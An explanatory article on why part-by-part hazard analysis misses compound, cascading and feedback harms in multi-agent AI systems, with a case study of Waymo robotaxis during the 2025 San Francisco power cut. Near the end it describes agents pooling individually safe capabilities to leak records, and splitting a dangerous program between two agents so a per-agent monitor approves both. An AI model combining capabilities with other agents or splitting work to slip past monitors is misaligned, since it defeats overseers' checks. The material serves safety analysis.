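# Compound, cascading and multi-system AI hazards that component-focused analysis misses

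## How hazards are identified, part by part

Hazard identification is the step of a risk assessment in which people list what could go wrong, before they judge how likely or severe each item is. Engineers developed the standard methods between the 1940s and the 1970s for weapons, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and most of these methods examine a system one part at a time. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly take the same approach, studying one model, one product or one type of failure. Such component-focused analysis catches many hazards, but it tends to miss harm that several systems produce together when they act on one another, rely on the same supplier, feed their outputs back as inputs or undergo small changes that add up over years.

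### Hazard, scenario and harm

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. If a chatbot can issue refunds with no upper limit, that is a hazard even on days when it issues none. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a technical standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, their property or the environment. Analysts of AI usually also count lost money, breaches of privacy and unfair refusals of service.

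*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a scenario as an ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. A well-formed scenario includes the initiating event, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between, the barriers that might stop them and the final damage. In the chatbot's case, a customer might claim a refund on a forged receipt. The chatbot cannot check receipts, so it pays, and the company loses the money because the weekly audit covers only large sums.

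Once the list exists, analysts estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario, and someone then decides which risks are acceptable and what to do about the rest. A scenario that nobody lists counts as zero in the total, which can cause a large error. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a numerical example. An analyst considers only the events inside a boundary drawn around a system, each with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Events just outside the boundary have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The engineers then duplicate the parts inside, and the calculated probability of failure drops to 1 in a million. The events outside have not changed, so they now account for most of the real risk, and the system is a hundred times more likely to fail than the calculation shows.

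### Failure mode and effects analysis

The oldest of the classical methods is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency avoided numerical risk analysis after an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for decades, until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

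*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes the part-by-part procedure in six steps. The analyst breaks the system down into its functions, lists the ways each part or function could fail (its failure modes), looks for the causes of each, and traces the effects, first locally and then on the whole system. The analyst then scores each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Finally, the analyst proposes ways to reduce the highest risks.

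Vesely and colleagues give an example with two amplifiers in parallel, where either one can carry the signal alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90 percent of failures the amplifier goes "open" and stops carrying the signal, which the analyst marks as non-critical because the other still works. In the remaining 10 percent it shorts, or fails in some other way that the analyst cautiously assumes will bring the system down. Adding up the critical rows of the analyst's table gives a system failure probability of 2 in 10,000. No row covers both amplifiers going open together, since each row holds one failure. This omission is harmless if the two fail independently, because the chance of a double opening is then below 1 in a million, but it may not be harmless if one power surge can open both.

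### One row for a customer-service agent

An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly plans, acts through tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and observes the result. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. One company may have built all of them, or they may belong to unrelated owners and interact only in use.

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers and can grant refunds and small goodwill vouchers. The table below shows one row of an FMEA for this agent, with the columns listed vertically. The scores are invented, but the columns follow common practice.

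| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Refund-policy search |
| Failure mode | Search returns last year's policy |
| Cause | Staff changed the policy page but did not update the search index |
| Effect on the agent | It promises a refund that the current policy excludes |
| Effect on the retailer | It pays money it does not owe, or breaks a promise |
| Detection | Weekly check of a sample of conversations |
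| Existing safeguard | A person approves refunds above $200 |
| Severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection | 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 |
| Action and owner | Search team to update the index with every policy change |

This row is useful because its cause is realistic and a named team can fix it by Friday. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI, includes changes in the documents a system searches among the faults that can pass straight into its answers.

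Now a customer sends a shopping agent, made by another company, to deal with the retailer. The agent is built to get the best offer and to ask again after a refusal. The retailer's agent may give a $5 voucher to a dissatisfied customer. By evening the shopping agent has asked forty times and holds forty vouchers, and thousands of other customers use the same product. Neither agent has malfunctioned. The "component" column lists only the retailer's own parts. An analyst could add the shopping agent but would have no failure mode to enter, because the agent is designed to ask again. The form traces effects only from the part up to the retailer, so it omits other shops with the same problem. Detection is limited because the retailer's logs hold only its own half of the exchange, and the analyst can name nobody in the last column who can change the other company's product. The retailer could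 cap its vouchers, and an analyst who had imagined this encounter would add a row for that, but nothing in the form prompts an analyst to imagine it.

Defenders of FMEA can fairly reply that this is a narrow use of the method. BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)*, the British edition of the international standard, applies it to hardware, software, human action and the interfaces between them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds communication failures and emergent collective behaviour to the faults to consider when several agents work together. An older variant, fault hazard analysis, even has the missing column, a space for any upstream component that could set off the fault. Engineers first used it successfully on the Minuteman III missile programme, and Vesely and colleagues recommend it for faults that cross from one organisation to another. But it was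 designed for projects in which one of the organisations acts as integrator. The retailer and the maker of the shopping agent have no integrator, and may not know of each other.

Shefa and Topcu compared FMEA with two other methods using the published literature, and judged it poorly suited to failures that arise from unforeseen interactions between components. They compared procedures and did not run a trial in which teams looked for the same hazards by different methods, but their judgment agrees with what the row shows.

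### Guide words

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1960s because its managers thought their reviews of new plants depended too much on who attended. The method spread through the industry after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people. In a HAZOP, a team divides the design into parts and states what each part is meant to do. It then applies a fixed set of guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early", "late") to every feature of each part and considers whether the resulting deviation could happen, why, and with what consequences.

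ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guide on the UK Ministry of Defence's safety website, works through the transfer of fuel from a tanker to a ship. Under "no flow", the team finds that a closed valve at the pump inlet could make the pump run dry, possibly causing a leak and a fire, and recommends a cut-out that stops a dry pump. Under "reverse flow", the team finds a less obvious hazard, that fuel could siphon back when a sailor disconnects the hose, and recommends a non-return valve. The same words would suit the retailer's agent. A team that applied "more" to vouchers might well have anticipated the forty vouchers.

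IEC (2001), in the first edition of its HAZOP standard, calls FMEA component-centred and HAZOP system-centred, because a HAZOP team works from a deviation both back to its causes and forward to its consequences. The standard also acknowledges that the team examines parts individually, although a serious hazard may involve several of them, and considers only parts that appear on the design drawing. According to the standard, following a deviation from one part into the next would help, but "in practice this is frequently not done".

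### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts at the other end, with the accident. The analyst names one undesired event, puts it at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and OR where any one is enough. Take a reactor that gets its cooling water through one valve, fed by two pumps, either of which is sufficient. The top event T is "no water reaches the reactor". Let C stand for "the valve fails closed", and A and B for the failure of each pump. With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND,

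T = C + A·B

The two terms are the tree's minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. Here, one set is the valve's failure and the other is the failure of both pumps.

Real trees seldom give such a short expression directly, so algebra is used to simplify it. Vesely and colleagues start from a longer tree that gives T = (A + B + C)·(C + A·B). When this is multiplied out, most of the terms contain C. Since C is sufficient alone, any term that combines C with something else adds nothing and drops out. A·A·B is just A·B, so the expression reduces to C + A·B again. A computer does the same for a tree with hundreds of branches, and may find pairs and triples that nobody had noticed.

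To get a probability, the analyst multiplies the failure probabilities within each set and adds the results, which is a good approximation when failures are rare and independent. In another of the handbook's examples, a pump can overfill a pressure tank until it bursts. A relay that sticks closed keeps the pump running, and this single failure accounts for 86 percent of the risk. Three pairs of failures contribute less than 0.1 percent each. They look negligible because the calculation treats the failures in each pair as independent. Vesely and colleagues report that the most common mistake students make when drawing this tree is to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch, which leaves out the relay.

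An event tree starts with one initiating event and moves forward in time, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for an AI model that writes convincing phishing messages and reaches the public without adequate safeguards. The tree branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. Each path ends in an outcome, from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on what came before. Analysts often use a fault tree to explain how each safeguard in the event tree could fail.

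Classical methods can thus capture combinations. Touzet and colleagues' sample fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign even spans companies, from the model that makes the fake videos to the platform whose recommendation algorithm spreads them. But an analyst has to think of a branch before the algebra can include it. Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree "is not a model of all possible system failures"; it covers one chosen event and only those causes the analyst found credible. Among more recent methods, STPA starts from control and FRAM from everyday variation in work, instead of from failures.

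### How AI developers look for hazards

AI developers have mostly identified hazards less formally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and finds mentions of expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method.

Hazard identification usually starts with a list of risk domains, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. For each domain, developers run capability evaluations, which test what one model can do, such as find a software flaw or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Before release, a red team tries to make one product misbehave and reports what worked. The findings may go into a risk register, a table with a row for each risk, its scores and the person responsible for it.

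Touzet and colleagues find two gaps in the public part of this work. Published scenarios tend to cover one domain at a time and seldom follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. Published estimates mostly measure capabilities, which are a source of risk. Developers often report these test scores as if they were the end of a scenario, but they belong at the start because they give little information about who would use the capabilities, against what target and by what route.

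Adopting the classical methods wholesale would not solve the problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that they assume analysts can specify the failure modes in advance, which is largely possible for a reactor but not for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. It does describe a more systematic proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the ways it can act and the areas of life it can affect, as well as how these interact. This is a real improvement on a workshop, but it still starts from a single AI system.

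The part-by-part approach still has merits that any replacement would have to match. It is tractable, because a system with 50 parts has only 50 single parts to examine, compared with 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Vesely and colleagues call the search through all combinations of failure modes "a truly Herculean task". The approach is also auditable, because an outsider can check that every part on the parts list has its rows and see what the team decided and why. ASEMS's *FMEA/FMECA* recommends the method above all for verifying that no single component failure can cause a catastrophe. Working part by part also gives each hazard an owner, usually whoever makes or runs the part, so that a finding reaches someone with the power to act on it.

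Engineers knew long before AI that hazards can be missed when each part has a separate owner. Vesely and colleagues write in their handbook that each subcontractor checks its own product, and that when the products are combined, failures appear that were not at all obvious from the separate parts. One of them had worked as a young man in a drawing office that designed minesweepers, where separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing, each content to work within its own field. When the groups finally combined their drawings of the gyro room, pipes and wiring ran into the ventilation ducts, and a drain from the toilet on the deck above kept the door from opening properly.

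## Compound, common-cause, cascading, feedback and cumulative scenarios

The minesweeper's designers caused trouble by putting designs that were each sound on their own into the same room. Separate systems can cause harm together in other ways too, and distinguishing these ways matters because they call for different safeguards.

### Five kinds of scenario

A reactor with two cooling pumps, either of which is sufficient, can illustrate all five kinds.

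| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound scenario | Two or more conditions together cause harm that none of them would cause alone | A mechanic takes one pump away for repair, and the other fails that week |
| Common-cause failure | Several parts fail at once because they share a cause | A flood in the pump room stops both pumps |
| Cascade | A disturbance passes from one system to the next | One pump stops and the other overheats under the full load, so the reactor shuts down and a city loses power |
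| Feedback loop | A system's output returns, directly or through other systems, as its input | A hot pump loses efficiency, so its controller runs it faster, which makes it hotter |
| Accumulation | Many small changes, each acceptable by itself, add up to harm without a triggering event | Limescale narrows the pipe a little each year until too little water gets through |

In a fault tree, a compound scenario is a minimal cut set with at least two members. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every accident, since even a simple fire needs fuel, air and a spark. The term is useful only for conditions that come and go and that people would normally tolerate one at a time, such as a pump being out for repair.

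A common-cause failure can look like a compound scenario because both pumps are out of action either way, but the probabilities differ greatly. As with the two amplifiers, multiplying the probabilities works only for independent failures. Because the flood disables both pumps, the chance of losing both is about the same as the chance of the flood.

A common-cause failure differs from a cascade in whether the second failure depends on the first. If the first pump had kept working, the flood would still have stopped the second pump, so the flood is a common cause. The overload would not have happened, so it is part of a cascade. A cascade becomes a feedback loop when the disturbance returns to a system it has already passed through, and the effects can then keep growing after the original disturbance has ended. Some loops are slow enough to resemble accumulation, but accumulation doesn't require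 a loop. Limescale, for example, builds up without one, and without any single event that an incident report could record.

### The same words in climate research and finance

Climate researchers use "compound" more broadly. *A typology of compound climate and weather events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any combination of drivers or hazards that adds to the risk for society or the environment. A driver is a process, such as a storm, that produces a hazard, such as a flood.

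One classification of compound weather events has four types. In a preconditioned event, an earlier state makes a hazard more damaging. In the north-eastern United States in 2010, for example, a warm spring brought maples into leaf early, and a May frost then damaged the young leaves. In a multivariate event, several hazards strike one place together, as when a storm swells the rivers and also drives the sea inland. In a temporally compounding event, hazards follow one another, as when bursts of heavy rain within a few weeks flooded the shores of Lago Maggiore. A spatially compounding event affects several places. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can bring drought to North America, north-eastern Brazil and South Africa, causing maize harvests to fail in all three.

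An engineer would call the maize losses a common-cause failure. They are not compound in the narrow sense, because each drought does harm by itself. Climate researchers sort events largely by when and where hazards strike, while engineers sort them by how one thing causes another, so the same event can have a label from each field. The full review, *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events*, acknowledges that some events fit more than one of the climate types.

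Systemic risk is the risk that an entire system breaks down, not just some of its parts. This definition comes from Kaufman and Scott's work on finance, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, count it among the most cited. It specifies how far the damage extends, so any of the five kinds of scenario could cause such a breakdown.

The legal scholar Schwarcz defines systemic risk by its mechanism, a cascade in which one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The European Union's AI Act limits the term to risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does not define the term but lists four categories of risk, including illegal content and harm to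 elections.

Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of single models, whereas research on finance has long focused on interactions. Their scheme includes widespread reliance on one model, which is a common-cause hazard, and recommendation algorithms that form feedback loops on large platforms.

### Five sorting questions

| Question | What the answer indicates |
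|---|---|
| Did any part breach its specification? | If not, the cause lies in the interaction or in the specification itself |
| Is there one shared cause? | If so, common-cause failure; if separate conditions merely coincided, a compound scenario |
| Does the disturbance move on to other systems? | If so, a cascade |
| Does output return as input? | If so, a feedback loop |
| Is there a triggering event? | If not, accumulation |

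An analyst should answer all five, since a yes to one does not exclude the others.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 driverless cars in the city.

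Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote assistance team, and the car waits until a person gives it. According to the company's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the confirmation requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the delays added to the existing congestion.

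Waymo (2026) gave the times in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. At 5:55 p.m., the company suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

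Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The Voice of San Francisco points out that some cars must have stopped more than once, though some reports described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The count may also include cars stuck in traffic, so it is an uncertain measure of the dark signals' effect. Waymo at first refused to release such figures, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

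*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed jointly with the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. Staff identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another completely blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building, and a dispatcher who called the company's hotline for emergency services was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called that hotline 31 times in about five hours, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line.

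SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent that day, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars.

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog instead. Waymo's explanation is plausible, but outsiders would need to know the number of requests to check it.

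### An illustrative queue

A rate of requests for remote help that is harmless from one car can overwhelm a team that serves many cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, and that they respond in "a matter of seconds" on average. None of the seven companies that replied to the senator disclosed how often their staff have to help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The numbers below are therefore invented to illustrate the mechanism.

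Suppose N = 600 cars are in the dark area, c = 20 assistants are free to serve them, and each answer takes an assistant s = 0.5 minutes. The team can then give c/s = 40 answers a minute. Let Z be the time a car drives between receiving one answer and sending its next request, counting only requests that need a person. On an ordinary day Z is 60 minutes, so the cars send about 10 requests a minute and keep five assistants busy.

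In the power cut, Z falls to 10 minutes. One car still takes up only 5 percent of one assistant's time. But 600 moving cars send 60 requests a minute, and the team can answer only 40, so a queue forms. A waiting car sends no new requests, which means that the queue stops growing once 400 cars are driving (400/10 = 40 requests a minute) and 200 are standing. Each of these waits 200/40 = 5 minutes. In general, once the whole team is busy, the time from request to answer is

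R = N·s/c − Z

| Driving time between requests (Z) | Requests per minute if all cars keep moving | Cars standing | Time to an answer (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 | 5 | 0.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 30 | 15 | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 120 | 400 | 10 minutes |

Tripling the ordinary number of requests makes no difference that other drivers would notice, but six times the ordinary number leaves a third of the cars standing. If requests arrived at random, some waiting would begin at a slightly lower request rate. A trial with one car would not reveal this, and neither would a trial with 200 cars and the same team. With each car sending one request every ten minutes, the team would receive only 20 requests a minute, half of what it can handle.

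### Sorting the case

The cars stopped and waited as designed, so no part of Waymo's operation clearly breached its specification. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" but no apparent software failure in the cars. The substation did fail, but an engineer listing its failure modes would have had little reason to consider the effects on robotaxis.

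Whether a stopped car has failed depends on what the specification requires. By industry convention, a car that cannot safely continue should reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over or stopping. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this lowers the immediate risk of a crash but does not keep the car out of other people's way. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for such stops. Under a strict standard, a car that paused in a travel lane might well have been in breach.

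The power cut was a shared cause because it put out the traffic signals for hundreds of cars at once. The cars also shared their software and a pool of assistants, whereas human drivers at the same junctions each decided alone. The cars all sent the same reasonable request at the same time rather than breaking down together, so this was not quite a common-cause failure.

The case is a cascade because the disturbance then spread from the grid to the traffic lights, the cars and the assistants, and from there to buses, ambulances and emergency dispatchers.

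The incident also contained feedback. Smith noticed in the pictures that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo acknowledged at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline. Someone calling to have a stalled car removed could therefore be left on hold while the car stayed where it was. In the illustrative queue, if blocked junctions cause extra requests and Z falls from 10 to 8 minutes, 280 cars are stopped instead of 200. Nobody has published figures showing how strong such loops were on the day. Congestion may have weakened them, because a car in a jam reaches fewer dark signals.

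The evidence is weaker for another feedback loop, in which the power cut led Waymos to obstruct firefighters and the obstruction prolonged the power cut. At 2:20 p.m. firefighters had to spend time moving a Waymo that was in their way at the substation whose failure had caused the power cut. But SFMTA does not report that this prolonged the power cut, and according to Waymo the backlog began only hours later.

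The fire was a sudden trigger, but accumulation also seems to have played a part. Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, that the rule had worked in smaller power cuts, and that it needed refining to match the company's current scale. The letter to Markey adds that better software has reduced the requests per mile and that staffing will change accordingly. That is sensible for ordinary days, but if the number of assistants per car falls along with ordinary demand, less capacity remains for an evening when all the cars need help at once. This gradual loss of margin is a form of drift, and it can leave the system more vulnerable to a sudden event.

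Finally, the case is compound. Waymo's cars had coped with smaller power cuts, and they coped with this one for the first few hours. The backlog required both a large, lasting power cut and a rule that sent many cars' requests to a limited team. In the climate researchers' terms, the event was preconditioned.

One evening in one city thus fits four of the kinds fairly well and has a trace of accumulation. This makes the typology a poor basis for statistics, because anyone counting incidents by kind would have to count this one several times or choose a kind arbitrarily. It works better as a checklist, because each kind that applies leads to a different safeguard, and an analyst who stopped at the first match would probably find only one. The company can counter the shared cause by informing all cars of a power cut before they send requests. To interrupt the cascade, it would have to get waiting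 cars out of the travel lane. To counter the feedback, it could first free the cars that block others. To address the lost margin, it would need to retest the confirmation rule whenever the fleet grows.

### Waymo's remedy and the criticism

Waymo's main remedy addresses the shared cause by letting the company mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. If that reduction moved the imaginary fleet from the ten-minute row of the table back to the twenty-minute row, the queue would disappear. An internal alert also now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the March hearing, Waymo also described a triage system for operational problems and more training for hotline staff. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told the broadcaster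 KQED, in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), that the company's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

Smith criticises the design of the whole service. To clear a jam, staff may have to free particular cars before others, and he argues that this is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a broader system. He also suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow far beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Smith was speculating, before Waymo had given its own explanation, but the backlog is consistent with his points. The remedy partly addresses his criticism, because marking a region changes how the whole fleet behaves, but it applies only to dark traffic signals.

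There had been warnings before the power cut. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 case in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response. SFMTA therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies must extend as their fleets grow, arguing that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". Here "systemic risk" means a danger that grows with the size of the fleet, which differs from its meanings in finance and in EU law. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the rulemaking needed to address.

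On 4 July 2026, traffic in San Francisco came to a standstill during the holiday celebrations. Waymo cars idling in the jam ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). The jam drains the batteries and the dead cars prolong the jam, a feedback loop that doesn't require a traffic-signal outage. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). By the end of the month, there was also a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

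## How harm can arise when every part meets its specification

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped and waited as their designers intended, and some of them still got in the way of firefighters. Safety engineers have a general argument about such cases, which runs in four steps:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings.
2. Component-focused analysis examines parts, and considers how each could depart from its specification.
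3. Parts that all keep to their specifications can still bring the whole into a harmful state.
4. An analyst can therefore complete a component-focused analysis, with every row filled in correctly, and still miss the harm.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, that safety is non-compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every part is safe. The first step, that safety is a property of the whole, is not enough, because a lorry's weight is also a property of the whole, yet we can work it out by adding up the weights of its parts.

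Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). Tests of fairness, robustness or alignment measure the model, which is only one component of a service. Good scores are necessary, but they do not establish that the service is safe. Treating a large model as a single component with nothing to interact with does not help, because it hides the many data sources, subsystems and human decisions that went into the model.

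### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He held that two features make a system prone to accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, with little slack to absorb it. When a system has both, he argued, separate failures will sooner or later combine and spread before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, and he concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. He thought extra safety devices would only add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety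 feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the two features but find the conclusion too pessimistic. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, but designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Some protections don't depend on a complete list of causes. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink.

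The accidents Perrow describes still begin with failures, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not treat failure as a requirement. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) distinguishes component-failure accidents, in which one or more parts break, from component-interaction accidents, in which the parts meet their specifications but their interaction causes harm. More reliable parts help prevent only the first kind. STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, is meant to cover both.

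### Mars Polar Lander

One of Leveson's best-known examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which fell silent on arriving at Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander was supposed to descend on rocket engines and shut them down when it touched the ground. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs detected contact, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. But the legs unfolded while the lander was still high above the surface, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a landing. The software stored this signal. When the lander neared the ground and the software began to act on the sensors, it shut down the engines at once. The lander was then probably about 130 feet up and hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

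In Leveson's reading, neither part failed. Such noise was normal for the sensors, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the noise. The accident came from an interaction that the designers had not considered.

The official inquiry makes the example less clear-cut. The lander sent no data during its descent, so other causes remain possible. But JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board of the laboratory that managed the mission, finds little doubt about the early shutdown and states that the software did not behave as intended. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) also reports missing code and inadequate testing. On this account, a part was defective, at least judged by what its makers wanted.

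Moreover, a classical method had found the hazard. After NASA lost a sister craft that September, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts, who drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The experts wrongly dismissed this hazard after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. This fits Kroll and colleagues' finding, from the history of disasters, that organisations often knew of the risks beforehand and did not act on them. The lander is good evidence that a hazard can arise from the interaction between a leg and a program, but it does little to show that part-by-part methods cannot identify such a hazard.

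### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a proof of the third step that does not depend on how one reads an accident report. Its model consists of capabilities and rules for which capabilities together unlock another. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that can be reached from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

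Take three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule:

{u₁, u₂} → f

Agent 1 holds only u₁. The rule also needs u₂, so it does not apply, and cl({u₁}) = {u₁}. Agent 1 is safe, and by the same reasoning so is agent 2, which holds only u₂. If the two agents work together, the rule applies:

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Safety is not compositional, because two sets of permissions that are each safe can be unsafe when combined. For example, one agent may have permission to read a company's customer records and another to send email to outside addresses. An auditor who examined each agent separately would approve both, but together the agents could leak the records.

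The rule is an AND gate from a fault tree, and {u₁, u₂} is a minimal cut set. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is "intentionally minimal" and that the phenomenon is not new. Logicians knew it from systems of if-then rules, and security engineers have studied for decades how an attacker can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and to add a procedure for checking them. An analyst works out the minimal unsafe sets once, which can be very slow for a large system. Any new group of agents is then unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets, which is quick to check.

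The proof shows that such pairs of agents can exist, but not how common they are. Spera also examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent contained at least one step that needed several earlier capabilities together. Such joint preconditions are therefore common in agents' work, although nothing suggests that the ones in these tasks were dangerous. An automatic rule identified many of them, and a check on two more benchmarks was still pending.

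The model also leaves out safeguards. Adding a capability can never make a set safer in the model, so a third agent that watches the other two would not help, although it might in practice. Someone also has to write down the rules, and if nobody thinks of {u₁, u₂} → f, the calculation will miss the leak, just as an FMEA would.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no regulator can keep a list of agents approved to interact with one another that admits every safe pair and excludes every unsafe one. Suppose sender 1 sends the number 1 and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1. A list that admits both of these pairs must include all four agents, so it also approves sender 1 with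 receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair.

In another of Franco and Gershenson's constructions, one agent runs the first part of a dangerous program and sends the result to another agent, which runs the rest. Neither part counts as the dangerous program, so a monitor that saw only one agent at a time would let both requests through, even if it could recognise that program perfectly. This avoids a possible objection to the earlier construction, that its receivers are plainly dangerous and a tester who fed them every possible message would discover this.

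### Agents that accept being switched off

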